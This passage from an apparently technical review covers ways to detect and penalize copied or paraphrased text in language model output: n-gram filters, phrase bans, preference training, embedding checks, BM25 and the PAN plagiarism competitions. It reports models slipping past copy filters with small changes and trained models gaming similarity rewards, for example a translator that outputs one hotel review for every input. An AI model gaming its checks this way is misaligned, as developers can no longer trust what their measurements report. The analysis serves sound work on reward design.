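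Normalization also needs testing on real output. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) examines the filter that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot applies to suggestions that match public code. According to its documentation, the filter ignored spacing, but near-copies with altered spacing still passed. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that replacing tabs with spaces was enough to get past it. Other near-copies passed with changed capitals or small errors. Normalization handles the capitals, but catching misspellings requires a measure that tolerates small differences, such as the number of single-character edits between two strings.

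Too much normalization creates false matches. Removing punctuation turns "1.5" into "15", and ignoring case makes "US" match "us". In most prose these false matches do little harm, and they are worth accepting to block an evasion that a model might otherwise learn over long training.

### Filters that block copied text

A filter on verbatim output restricts what a model can write without changing the model itself, so it shows which alternatives the model already tends to produce when it cannot copy.

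Ippolito and colleagues built a strict filter of this kind, called MemFree decoding. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a 10-gram from a stored list. If so, the filter blocks that token and the model picks another. The list held all the 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, the models' training data. The researchers stored it in a 1.6-gigabyte Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that isn't there.

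Tests of the filter used models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Each prompt was 50 tokens from a training document, and the model wrote the next 50. The filter greatly reduced similarity to the true continuation, but many outputs remained close to it. Average similarity stayed near 0.6, even for the larger models, on BLEU, which scores n-gram overlap from 0 to 1. Where copying survived, the filter had often changed only a few tokens, such as one after every ten. The models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued the memorized text.

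The filter removed the most likely next token, but the second most likely token often continued the same passage. This happened even though these models had not been trained against the filter. Training against such a filter would therefore start from a model that already evades it some of the time.

Another weakness of blocking the last token of an n-gram is that the tokens before it stay in place, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*. Their system, BloomScrub, checks the finished text instead. It normalizes case, spacing and punctuation, looks up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter, and joins overlapping matches into longer quotes. If a quote exceeds the length limit, a second model rewrites the text to remove it, and the process repeats. If such quotes remain after the last attempt, the system can return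 a refusal.

On one set of news articles, the longest run of text that any output shared with the true continuation was 542 characters without protection, 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub. Without protection, the model scored 47.9% on questions about facts in the articles, compared with 45.0% with MemFree and 47.8% with BloomScrub. Zhang and colleagues wanted to preserve the facts because US copyright generally does not protect them. BloomScrub therefore succeeds when it rewords a passage and keeps the content, but the same rewrite would be an evasion if the aim were new content. BloomScrub's guarantee against long quotes depends on its ability to refuse, so a reward based on the same check would also need to penalize unnecessary refusals.

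### Banning overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used phrase bans for a different purpose, to remove stock phrases that make machine-written fiction repetitive. They compared 2,000 stories from each model with human writing and listed the words and phrases each model overused most. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers did.

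Banning tokens is the crudest way to suppress unwanted phrases. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also removes every other word that begins with it. The Antislop sampler instead waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, then returns to its first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s) and samples again. The value of s runs from 0 for no ban to 1 for a complete ban.

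Intermediate values of s allow a phrase when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely option, "mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "mural". The sampler discards options with less than a tenth of the top probability, so "tapestry" stays.

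At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase, and writing quality rose slightly. But frequent backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000, so Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the phrases.

Each training example consists of an unfinished text, the token that would begin a banned phrase, and several plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), raises the alternatives above the banned token. For an alternative c and a banned token r, the loss before weighting is

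log(1 + e^(m − Δ)), with Δ = y[c] − y[r]

Here y is the model's raw score for a token and m is the lead the alternative should reach. The weight on this loss shrinks as Δ approaches m and is zero once Δ reaches m, so the loss then stops increasing the alternative's lead. Two other terms keep scores near their original values, loosely for the tokens in the example and tightly for all others.

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. DPO used one alternative per example and had no comparable cut-off. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. Diversity measures the variety of vocabulary relative to the original model, which is set at 100.

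| Method | Banned phrases | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

Banning 8,000 patterns token by token lowered quality to 28. On a separate test of much longer stories, the original model scored 51.3, while models trained with FTPO scored between 47.5 and 52.3 and those trained with DPO scored between 26.9 and 36.6. FTPO was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed 66% of the banned phrases. The team trained only that model's output layer because it tended to repeat itself after preference training.

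A model can have a high suppression rate even when training has ruined its writing. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the cut-off at m, suppression rose to 98.2%, the highest of the trained models in that comparison, but writing quality fell to 19.6 and the model collapsed into repeating single words.

The training examples teach the model to replace banned wording with alternatives it was already likely to produce. In one, the text reads "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya". If one replacement becomes too common, it turns into a new stock phrase. The Antislop software can run extra rounds that, according to its configuration file, "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned". But the published settings for the run with 2,000 phrases add no new bans after the first round, and the suppression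 rate counts only phrases on the list, so it doesn't measure new ones. The diversity scores are indirect evidence that FTPO spread its replacements more widely than DPO did.

A banned word can also return in another form. Jon and colleagues trained their translation model to accept a list of banned words with each sentence. It avoided 91% of them by exact spelling. But when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form, they found that another 25% of the banned words had reappeared with a different ending, so the model had avoided only about 66%.

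They then trained a version with word stems in place of full words. This narrowed the gap between the two measures from 25 percentage points to 17, but only because more of the banned words appeared in their original spelling. The share of banned words that appeared in any form rose from 34% to 39%, and translation quality fell from 38.5 to 36.9 BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100). A developer should therefore count all forms of a banned word, even if the penalty covers only one.

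### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues wanted models to paraphrase memorized text instead of reciting it, so a check on wording fits their aim.

They gave a model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the real ones. The 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely became training examples. A larger model paraphrased each passage, and DPO then trained the original model to prefer the paraphrase y to the memorized text x. The loss is

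−log σ(β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β · log[π(x)/π₀(x)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and π, π₀ and β are the trained model, the starting model and a scaling factor. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the paraphrase relative to that of the original.

The share of test prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B reproduced much of the true continuation (ROUGE-L above 0.5) fell from 15.6% to 1.6% for books and from 33.4% to 21.6% for web pages. In creative writing, the share of 11-grams that occurred in the Pile fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. None of the test passages had been in the training examples, so what the model learned about memorized text applied to other passages too.

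Training on the paraphrases alone, without the originals as rejected examples, reduced book copying only to 11.8%, and using random passages in place of memorized ones reduced it only to 12.6%. The effect seems to depend on directly contrasting text the model has memorized with text it has not.

The training also made the model much worse at quoting. When asked for the opening of a named book or poem in the public domain, the original Llama model gave a close match 26.5% of the time, and the trained one 1.5%. To fix this, Chen, Brahman and colleagues added an instruction to each example that either allowed or forbade copying, reversed the preference when copying was allowed, and mixed in ordinary preference data. After Tulu 3 was trained this way, its rate of accurate quotation was 27.5% when the instruction allowed copying, compared with 28.0% originally. When the instruction forbade copying,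 web copying fell from 19.9% to 7.6%. Telling the original Tulu model not to copy reduced it only to 16.0%.

In Tulu's stories, plain ParaPO training mainly reduced long matches with the Pile. The share of 11-grams found in the Pile fell from 7.5% to 3.8%, while the share of 5-grams fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%. The researchers suggest that the model starts to reproduce a passage and then departs from it. They may be right, but the 5-gram share had little room to show a change because almost every 5-gram was already in the Pile.

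### Literal and non-literal copying

A US court warned in 1930 that if copyright protected only the literal text, a plagiarist would "escape by immaterial variations". *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) cites this ruling as a reason to measure literal and non-literal copying separately.

To measure literal copying, researchers gave models 200 words from a copyrighted novel and compared the next 50 words with the original, counting a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 as copying. To measure non-literal copying, they gave models an opening based on an event in a known novel and asked for an original story that continued from it. One program checked which of about 20 major events from the novel appeared in the story, and another searched for its characters' names. A story counted as copying if it passed a threshold of five events or three characters.

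They ran this test with and without MemFree. Chen, Brahman and colleagues later ran it on Tulu 3 before and after ParaPO training, using a lower ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of outputs that counted as copying in each case.

| Model and measure | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, MemFree | 2.4 → 0.3 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 10.3 → 10.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, MemFree | 10.5 → 0.6 | 6.9 → 7.2 | 15.6 → 15.5 |
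| Tulu 3 8B, ParaPO | 0.1 → 0.0 | 2.0 → 1.2 | 5.9 → 6.4 |

MemFree nearly eliminated literal copying but barely changed how often plots and characters were copied. The ParaPO result is less clear. If the test used all 1,770 of CopyBench's story prompts, the percentages mean that event copying fell from 36 stories to 22 and character copying rose from 104 to 113. With counts this small, both changes could easily be due to chance. Human readers also confirmed only 68% of the events that the event detector reported.

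Non-literal copying can fall after other kinds of training. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B copied events in 1.2% of stories and characters in 4.2%, compared with 6.9% and 15.6% for the base model. Meta did not publish the training data, so the cause is unknown. Copying does not always fall, however. A version of Llama 2 13B with openly documented preference training copied events in 1.5% of stories, compared with 0.3% for its base model.

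*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reduces copying without matching strings. It combines a capable model with a "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the combined prediction stays as close as possible to the capable model's while keeping its KL divergence from the safe model's within a fixed limit. This closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models.

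All six copying measures behind that figure compare wording. They include ROUGE-L, the longest common substring and MinHash, a fast estimate of the Jaccard score. But the limit applies to the whole distribution of outputs, so in principle it also restricts retellings that the safe model would rarely write. Openly licensed text may summarize a famous plot, though, which would make the safe model likely to retell it.

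String and n-gram checks can work for limits on wording, such as a cap on long quotes or a ban on stock phrases, if the developer normalizes the text and counts inflected forms. They cannot enforce limits on reusing content, because no choice of n separates a thorough paraphrase from new content. They also don't suit rules about crediting sources, because they penalize a properly attributed quotation and pass an unattributed paraphrase.

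## Embedding similarity

An embedding check compares the meaning of two texts instead of their wording, so it can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with its source. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a text. The neural network that produces it learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. Training moves the vectors in each pair closer together and those of unrelated sentences further apart.

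### How the check works

The program splits the source and the output into sentences or paragraphs and computes a vector for each piece. For every piece of the output, it then finds the source piece with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

Here u · v multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), u · v is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0. Vectors that point the same way score 1. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

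A cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, because the typical score depends on the embedding model and the kind of text. The developer therefore picks a threshold using examples with known labels. In the earlier example, the copies scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the original texts scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 raises recall from 50% to 75% and precision from 67% to 75%. Lowering it to 0.15 gives 100% recall and 57% precision. Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this example, that threshold is 0.35.

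The threshold of 0.35 works only for texts like these. If the original texts were closer to the source's topic and each scored 0.2 higher, the threshold would flag three of them along with the three copies, and precision would fall to 50%.

BERTScore applies the same idea to single tokens. It gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, then matches every token in one text with the most similar token in the other. Precision is the average similarity of these matches over the output's tokens, recall is the average over the reference's tokens, and the usual score is the F1 of the two.

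### Paraphrases that word overlap misses

Word-overlap checks miss full paraphrases, such as the earlier one about road space, and they can also rate sentences with opposite meanings as similar. Wahle (2025) points out in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning. The two versions still have a ROUGE-L score of 0.93.

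Text written by language models can also score low on word overlap with its source but high on similarity of meaning. In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 and T5 write several paraphrases of each passage. They kept candidates with high scores for meaning, including BERTScore, and low scores for word overlap. For a sentence about Bill Gates's later career, one candidate kept the original word order and another moved the opening phrase to the end. The first had a ROUGE-L of 0.64 and a BERTScore of 0.84, and the second had 0.35 and 0.83.

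The selected paraphrases were hard to recognize. People judging whether a text was original or machine-paraphrased were right 53% of the time for GPT-3, barely above chance, and 82% of the time for SpinnerChief, a commercial tool that tries to replace every fourth word with a synonym. PlagScan, a commercial plagiarism detector, also performed at chance on GPT-3's paraphrases. The best detector was GPT-3 itself, with an F1 of 64% to 67%, depending on the source of the texts.

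Older paraphrasing tools were easier to detect. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021), the neural network Longformer beat simpler machine-learning classifiers on SpinnerChief's default output by about 10 percentage points on average.

In the 2022 study, the participants and the neural detectors classified each text by itself, so they could not compare a paraphrase with its original. A copying penalty can detect a paraphrase more easily when the source is in the prompt, because it can compare the two texts directly.

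### The PAN 2025 competition

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis, held plagiarism tasks from 2009 to 2015 and revived them in 2025 with language models as the plagiarists. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, describe how they built the data:

1. They sampled 100,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv, spread evenly over its subject categories. An embedding model for scientific papers paired each one with the paper most similar to it.
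2. In the second paper of each pair, they selected paragraphs to replace and matched each with a similar paragraph from the first. Embeddings supplied half of the matching score, shared words 40% and the similarity of section titles 10%.
3. A language model paraphrased the source paragraph, and the result replaced the selected paragraph without a citation. The models were Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral with 7 billion.

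The prompt for 60% of the paragraphs was a simple request for a paraphrase suited to a professional audience. The prompt for another 30% was a request for a thorough reformulation, with the added instruction "The less token overlap, the better," which is also what a word-overlap penalty rewards. The prompt for the remaining 10% also included the preceding paragraph, so that the new text would fit its surroundings.

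Some pairs contained no plagiarism. By design, 5% of pairs were unchanged and another 20% were "altered", meaning that a model had rewritten some of the second paper's own paragraphs without using the first paper. About half of the plagiarized papers also contained a few altered paragraphs. A detector that only recognized machine-written prose would wrongly flag altered paragraphs as plagiarism. The final collection had 78,038 pairs, of which the organizers kept 7,904 for testing.

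Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran three embedding baselines. Each compared paragraphs by cosine similarity, with a threshold chosen on the training pairs. One used Linq-Embed-Mistral, a model built for finding relevant documents, and the others used the general language models Qwen2 and Llama. A fourth baseline, from the 2012 competition, normalized spaces and punctuation and looked for runs of overlapping n-grams. Four teams also entered systems, mostly based on sentence embeddings.

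The organizers then ran nearly all of these systems on data from the 2012 competition. The table gives recall and precision, averaged so that short and long passages count equally, followed by the competition's overall score.

| System | 2025: recall | precision | overall | 2012: recall | precision | overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
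| Qwen2 embeddings | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Llama embeddings | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Foshan University team | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2012 word overlap | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

On the 2025 data, Linq found 83% of the plagiarism and the word-overlap baseline found 5%. On the 2012 data, the baseline had the best overall score of any system. It flagged little text, but nearly all of it was plagiarized, while more than half of what Linq flagged was not.

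Part of this reversal comes from how the programs split the texts. The older data included short copied passages, and the embedding baselines, which work on whole paragraphs, reported each case about eight times or more. The competition penalizes repeated detections. Without that penalty, Linq's recall and precision on the 2012 data give an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for word overlap. The Foshan University system compares sentences and did not have this problem, yet its recall fell from 0.56 to 0.04. Its threshold came from the 2025 training data, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues conclude that none of the approaches was robust to a change of data.

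Detection also depended on how the paraphrases were worded. Almost every system found more plagiarism in paraphrases from the simple prompt than in those from the other two. Mistral's paraphrases were the easiest to detect, possibly because it was the smallest and weakest of the three models. Current models paraphrase much better, so a check like Linq may now find less than 83%.

### False alarms from a shared topic

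Two of the embedding baselines, Qwen2 and Llama, flagged innocently altered paragraphs more often than plagiarized ones, Llama about twice as often. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suggest that this happened because they paired papers on the same topic, so even unrelated paragraphs in a pair have similar embeddings. The four teams' systems flagged altered paragraphs less often than plagiarized ones.

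A good answer to a question about a source will usually be on the source's topic, so its embedding can be similar to the source's even if it copies nothing. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) describes this effect in a reward for written explanations. Cosine similarity was high between explanations in general, so the reward subtracts a baseline computed from the average embedding of random examples, then multiplies the result by four to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1.

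However, subtracting a baseline may do little to improve a penalty, because comparing answers within a group already cancels whatever they share. If the penalty is the cosine itself, this comparison largely removes the similarity due to a common topic. If the penalty is a fixed deduction above a threshold, false positives remain, because the deduction applies to some acceptable answers and not others.

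Linq's precision was 0.45, so if a reward function subtracted a fixed amount for every passage Linq flagged, about 55% of the deductions would fall on wrongly flagged passages. Linq was more precise on long passages, and its precision weighted by length was 0.58. A deduction proportional to length would therefore put about 42% of the total penalty on wrongly flagged text.

Such a penalty could still discourage copying. If 25 of every 100 paragraphs reuse the source, a check with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.45 flags about 21 of them, along with about 25 of the 75 that don't. Copied paragraphs are therefore penalised 83% of the time and the others 34% of the time, so on average training favours paragraphs that aren't copied. It also favours paragraphs that stray from the source's topic, because they are less likely to be flagged by mistake. A model could thus lower its penalty by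 answering a slightly different question.

As training reduces copying, a larger share of the check's deductions are mistaken. If copying falls to 5 paragraphs in 100 and the check still flags the same shares of copied and uncopied paragraphs, it flags about 4 copied paragraphs and 32 uncopied ones. Its precision falls to 11%.

False alarms also make a check less effective against paraphrase. In the worked example, where a policy can either paraphrase or write different content, banning everything flagged by a check with 83% recall and no false alarms would divide the odds of paraphrase by about 6. If the check also flagged 34% of the different content, the ban would divide the odds by only about 4. Halving β to 0.25 would more than cancel this reduction in both cases.

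### Similarity scores as rewards

PAN tested these checks on fixed texts. Most experiments that train a model on a similarity score reward the model for matching a reference answer rather than penalize it for matching a source. Rewarding similarity makes bad texts with high scores more common, while penalizing it makes copies with low scores more common, so failures under a reward are only indirect evidence about a penalty. They do show whether a score still tracks meaning once a model trains on it.

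In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) further trained working translation models, each to raise a single automatic score. One of these scores was BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to judge how well a translation matches a reference. Training an English–German model on BLEURT raised that score by 15% and reduced BLEU to zero. The model had learned to write a positive hotel review whatever the English sentence was about. Two nearly identical versions of this review made up more than a third of its output on the test set. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 even when the reference was "123".

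BERTScore held up much better in the same experiment. Training on it raised BERTScore and BLEU by 0.7% each, and the other scores stayed fairly stable. But BERTScore stopped improving after a few steps, so this test put little optimization pressure on it. BERTScore matches each token, which may explain why no single sentence could score well against every reference. Yan and colleagues made the other scores more robust by adding word-level constraints.

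BERTScore did worse as a reward when answers were longer. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models with Group Relative Policy Optimization to answer questions and follow instructions. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage rated 4 or higher.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
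|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 53.2 |
| BERTScore reward | 6.5 | 47.9 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 8.8 | 40.7 |
| PrefBERT reward | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| Imitation of the references | 14.6 | 14.1 |

For the smaller model, BERTScore was an even worse reward than word overlap. Li, Chang and colleagues developed PrefBERT, a small network that also compares an answer with a reference but was trained on about 19,000 examples with quality ratings.

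The result does not prove that the models exploited errors in BERTScore. Models trained only to imitate the reference answers also did badly, and many of the references were Reddit posts. GPT-4 may have rated the trained models' answers poorly because they had become more like the references, in which case BERTScore measured similarity correctly but similarity was the wrong goal.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) avoids this problem because its goal was to recover the content of the reference. The study trained a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. Preference training on about 18,000 pairs ranked by BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged. It also slightly lowered two other scores, which used questions about the text to measure how much of its gist and detail survived. Training on either of those scores instead raised both and lowered BERTScore.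 BERTScore was therefore a poor guide to which reconstruction of a text preserved more of its content. A penalty based on BERTScore would need to make the same kind of distinction, between answers that reuse more or less of one source.

Embedding rewards can also work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, rewarded a model for cosine similarity to reference texts in Tibetan–Chinese translation. With a threshold τ, the reward is

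R = max(0, (cos − τ) / (1 − τ))

so it starts at 0 for a barely adequate translation and reaches 1 for a perfect match. Average similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.72. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45, so the gain was not confined to the score in training. The reward also needed a rule against mixing languages, because the multilingual embeddings could give mixed text a high score.

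A trained model can also exploit a language model used in place of embeddings. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to compare a trained model's critiques with those of human reviewers. When the reward was the share of human points covered, the trained model learned to write too many critiques. When the reward was F1, it eventually repeated the same critique over and over, and its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

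### Similarity scores as penalties

The clearest test of an embedding penalty comes from *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model, the Challenger, to write mathematics questions and another, the Solver, to answer them. The Challenger received the highest reward when about half of the Solver's attempts agreed on an answer, a sign that the question was neither too easy nor too hard. A penalty discouraged repeated questions.

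R-Zero, an earlier system, used BLEU to group the questions in each batch by word overlap. Each question's repetition penalty was the share of the batch in its group. The penalty fell steadily during training, but the questions became more repetitive. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. A question about chickens and rabbits might reappear as one about cars and wheels, with different words but the same calculation.

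Li, He and colleagues replaced the wording check in two steps. A language model first turned each question into a short Python program that solves it, with generic variables in place of chickens or cars. An embedding model then produced a vector for the program, and the penalty compared it with those of the other questions in the batch and with a memory of past questions:

P = 0.5 · max(0, M − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, A − 0.25)

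M is the highest cosine similarity to any past question, and A is the average similarity to all of them. The M term penalizes near-copies of a single question, and the A term penalizes questions in an area that many earlier ones covered. With this system, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

The improvement came from several changes. R-Zero's penalty looked only at the current batch, so it could not discourage repeats from earlier rounds, whatever similarity measure it used. Removing the penalty on past questions and the replay of old exercises lowered the Solver's average score on mathematics tests from 52.6 to 49.6, a larger drop than any other change caused. Embedding the questions without first turning them into programs lowered it to 50.8. Li, He and colleagues do not report how these changes affected the share of duplicates, so it is unclear how much embeddings contributed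 to the improvement.

More than half of the questions were still duplicates at the end, and the Challenger had only 25 training steps to find weaknesses in the new penalty. The test therefore shows that an embedding penalty can work better than a wording penalty under light optimization pressure, but not how well it would work in a long run.

There is even less direct evidence on copying. None of these experiments penalized a policy for embedding similarity to a source in its prompt and then had independent readers check whether the output kept the source's content. The PAN results suggest that such a policy would produce some paraphrases that score below the threshold from the start, since Linq missed 17% of the paraphrases in that test.

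A policy might also get around the check by diluting a copied sentence with unrelated ones. Suppose a paragraph's vector is roughly the sum of its sentences' vectors, all of the same length. If one sentence repeats the source and four others are on unrelated subjects, with a cosine of 0 between any two of the five, the paragraph's similarity to the source sentence is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. A check with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the copied sentence, which would score 1 by itself. Comparing sentences as well as paragraphs would catch this case, but a policy could still spread one borrowed idea over several sentences. A developer can test for both problems before training by padding and splitting known copies and measuring how far their scores fall.

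## Rare terms, numbers and searching for the source

A writer who rewords a technical passage usually keeps some of it unchanged, because the names of chemical elements, instruments and people often have no synonyms, and changing a measured value makes the sentence false. Some checks look for these names and numbers and give little weight to other words. They also ignore word order, so they can link a paraphrase to its source even when the two have no three-word sequence in common.

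### How BM25 scores a match

BM25 is a formula that search engines use to rank documents by how well they match a query. In a check for copying, the model's output is the query q and each possible source is a document d:

BM25(q, d) = Σ w(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/L_avg)]

The sum runs over the words t that occur in both texts. Each word occurs f times in the source, L is the source's length, and L_avg is the average document length in the collection. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repetition counts. With k₁ = 1.2 and a source of average length, one occurrence multiplies a word's weight by 1, ten occurrences multiply it by 1.96, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. The constant b, usually about 0.75, sets how strongly the formula corrects for long documents, which contain more words of every kind.

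The weight depends on how many of the N documents in the collection contain the word:

w(t) = log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

Here n is the number of documents that contain the word. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* notes that a word in more than half the documents would get a negative weight, so programs can set a minimum of zero.

Rare words get more weight because they are stronger evidence of a link between two texts. Suppose 0.4% of papers contain "niobium" and 0.2% contain "millikelvin". If the two words were independent, fewer than one paper in 100,000 would contain both. BM25 adds logarithms, which is like multiplying odds, so it treats words as if they were independent. But papers on superconducting circuits often use both words, so BM25 overstates the evidence when two texts merely share a topic.

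### A paraphrase scored by hand

A source sentence might read, "We cooled the niobium resonator to 20 millikelvin and measured a coherence time of 34 microseconds." A paraphrase might read, "A resonator made from niobium held its quantum state for 34 microseconds at 20 millikelvin." The two sentences share no sequence of three words, so a trigram check scores the paraphrase 0.

They do share seven words, counting numbers as words. The table gives invented but plausible counts for a collection of 100,000 papers.

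| Shared word | Papers containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| millikelvin | 200 | 6.21 |
| niobium | 400 | 5.52 |
| microseconds | 1,000 | 4.59 |
| resonator | 2,000 | 3.89 |
| 34 | 20,000 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 60,000 | 0 |
| a | 99,900 | 0 |

For simplicity, this calculation ignores the rest of the source paper and assumes the paper has average length. Each word then counts once at its full weight, and the paraphrase scores 21.6. An exact copy also matches "cooled", "coherence" and "measured". If those words appear in 5,000, 4,000 and 35,000 papers respectively, the copy scores 28.3, so the paraphrase scores about three-quarters as much as the copy.

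Three other sentences show the weaknesses of the score:

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| The paraphrase | 21.6 |
| The paraphrase with "μs" and "mK" for the units | 10.8 |
| "An aluminium resonator held its quantum state for 50 microseconds at 10 millikelvin." | 14.7 |
| "A metal device held its quantum state briefly when very cold." | 0 |

The aluminium sentence reports a different experiment, yet it scores higher than the paraphrase with abbreviated units. The last sentence avoids detection completely but omits the material, the temperature and the duration.

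### The PAN 2026 competition

The organizers of the 2025 PAN competition hid paraphrased paragraphs in otherwise genuine papers. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) calls that task unrealistic and says that simple embedding comparisons could find the paragraphs relatively easily. For 2026, the organizers had language models write whole articles from several sources, and entrants had to find those sources among 100,000 scientific papers.

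In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the articles from 1,000 arXiv papers, matching each with three related papers and leaving out near-duplicates. A model merged two papers into a new article, then merged most of these articles with a third paper, and some with a fourth as well. At each merge, it combined the two abstracts, shortened the result to about a third of its length, and wrote a full article to fit the shortened abstract. The researchers instructed the model to paraphrase, and not to copy large chunks or invent experiments or numerical results.

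Four open models wrote 898 usable articles: GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters), Qwen 3.5 (27 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion). A length filter kept about 70% of the articles. Two other language models graded those that passed out of 10, and a third model used the grades to choose 50 from each writer. Of the final 200 articles, 32 had two sources, 122 had three and 46 had four.

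The graders favoured articles whose sources a search could recover. They gave points for distinctive terms, visible traces of more than one source, and traces spread over several sections, but marked down articles that were too easy to trace. One grader gave the chosen articles an average of 8.0 and the rejected ones 5.9. Because the articles were selected to retain traces, the results are weaker evidence of what a model would write without such a filter.

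#### How nDCG@10 works

The main measure was nDCG@10, which scores the first ten papers in each ranked list. Each true source has a relevance grade r, and a source at position i contributes

(2^r − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

The program adds up these contributions and divides by the total for a perfect ranking, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Sources merged later leave more text in the article and get higher grades. For three sources, the grades are 1, 1 and 2, in the order they were merged.

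A perfect ranking of three sources puts the last-merged one first and scores 3 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 4.13. A system that ranks that source first and misses the other two gets 3/4.13, or 0.73. A system that ranks the two earlier sources first and second and misses the last-merged one gets 1.63/4.13, or 0.39. A system can therefore get a high score, or a high average, while missing sources.

#### Results

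The organizers supplied three baselines. One ranked papers by BM25, using the whole article as the query. Another compared a single Linq embedding of the article with an embedding of each paper. The third counted matching numbers, because language models rarely change them when they paraphrase. Six teams entered, and four beat BM25.

The table shows nDCG@10 on the filtered articles, the average share of sources found in the top 10 and top 100, and nDCG@10 on a less restricted "one-shot" set.

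| System | nDCG@10 | Top 10 | Top 100 | One-shot nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP: sentences, BM25 and embeddings | 0.799 | 0.854 | 0.963 | not tested |
| FosuAI: paragraphs, BM25 only | 0.626 | 0.630 | not available | 0.699 |
| BM25 baseline | 0.553 | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.477 |
| Linq embedding baseline | 0.391 | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.450 |
| Matching numbers | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.065 |

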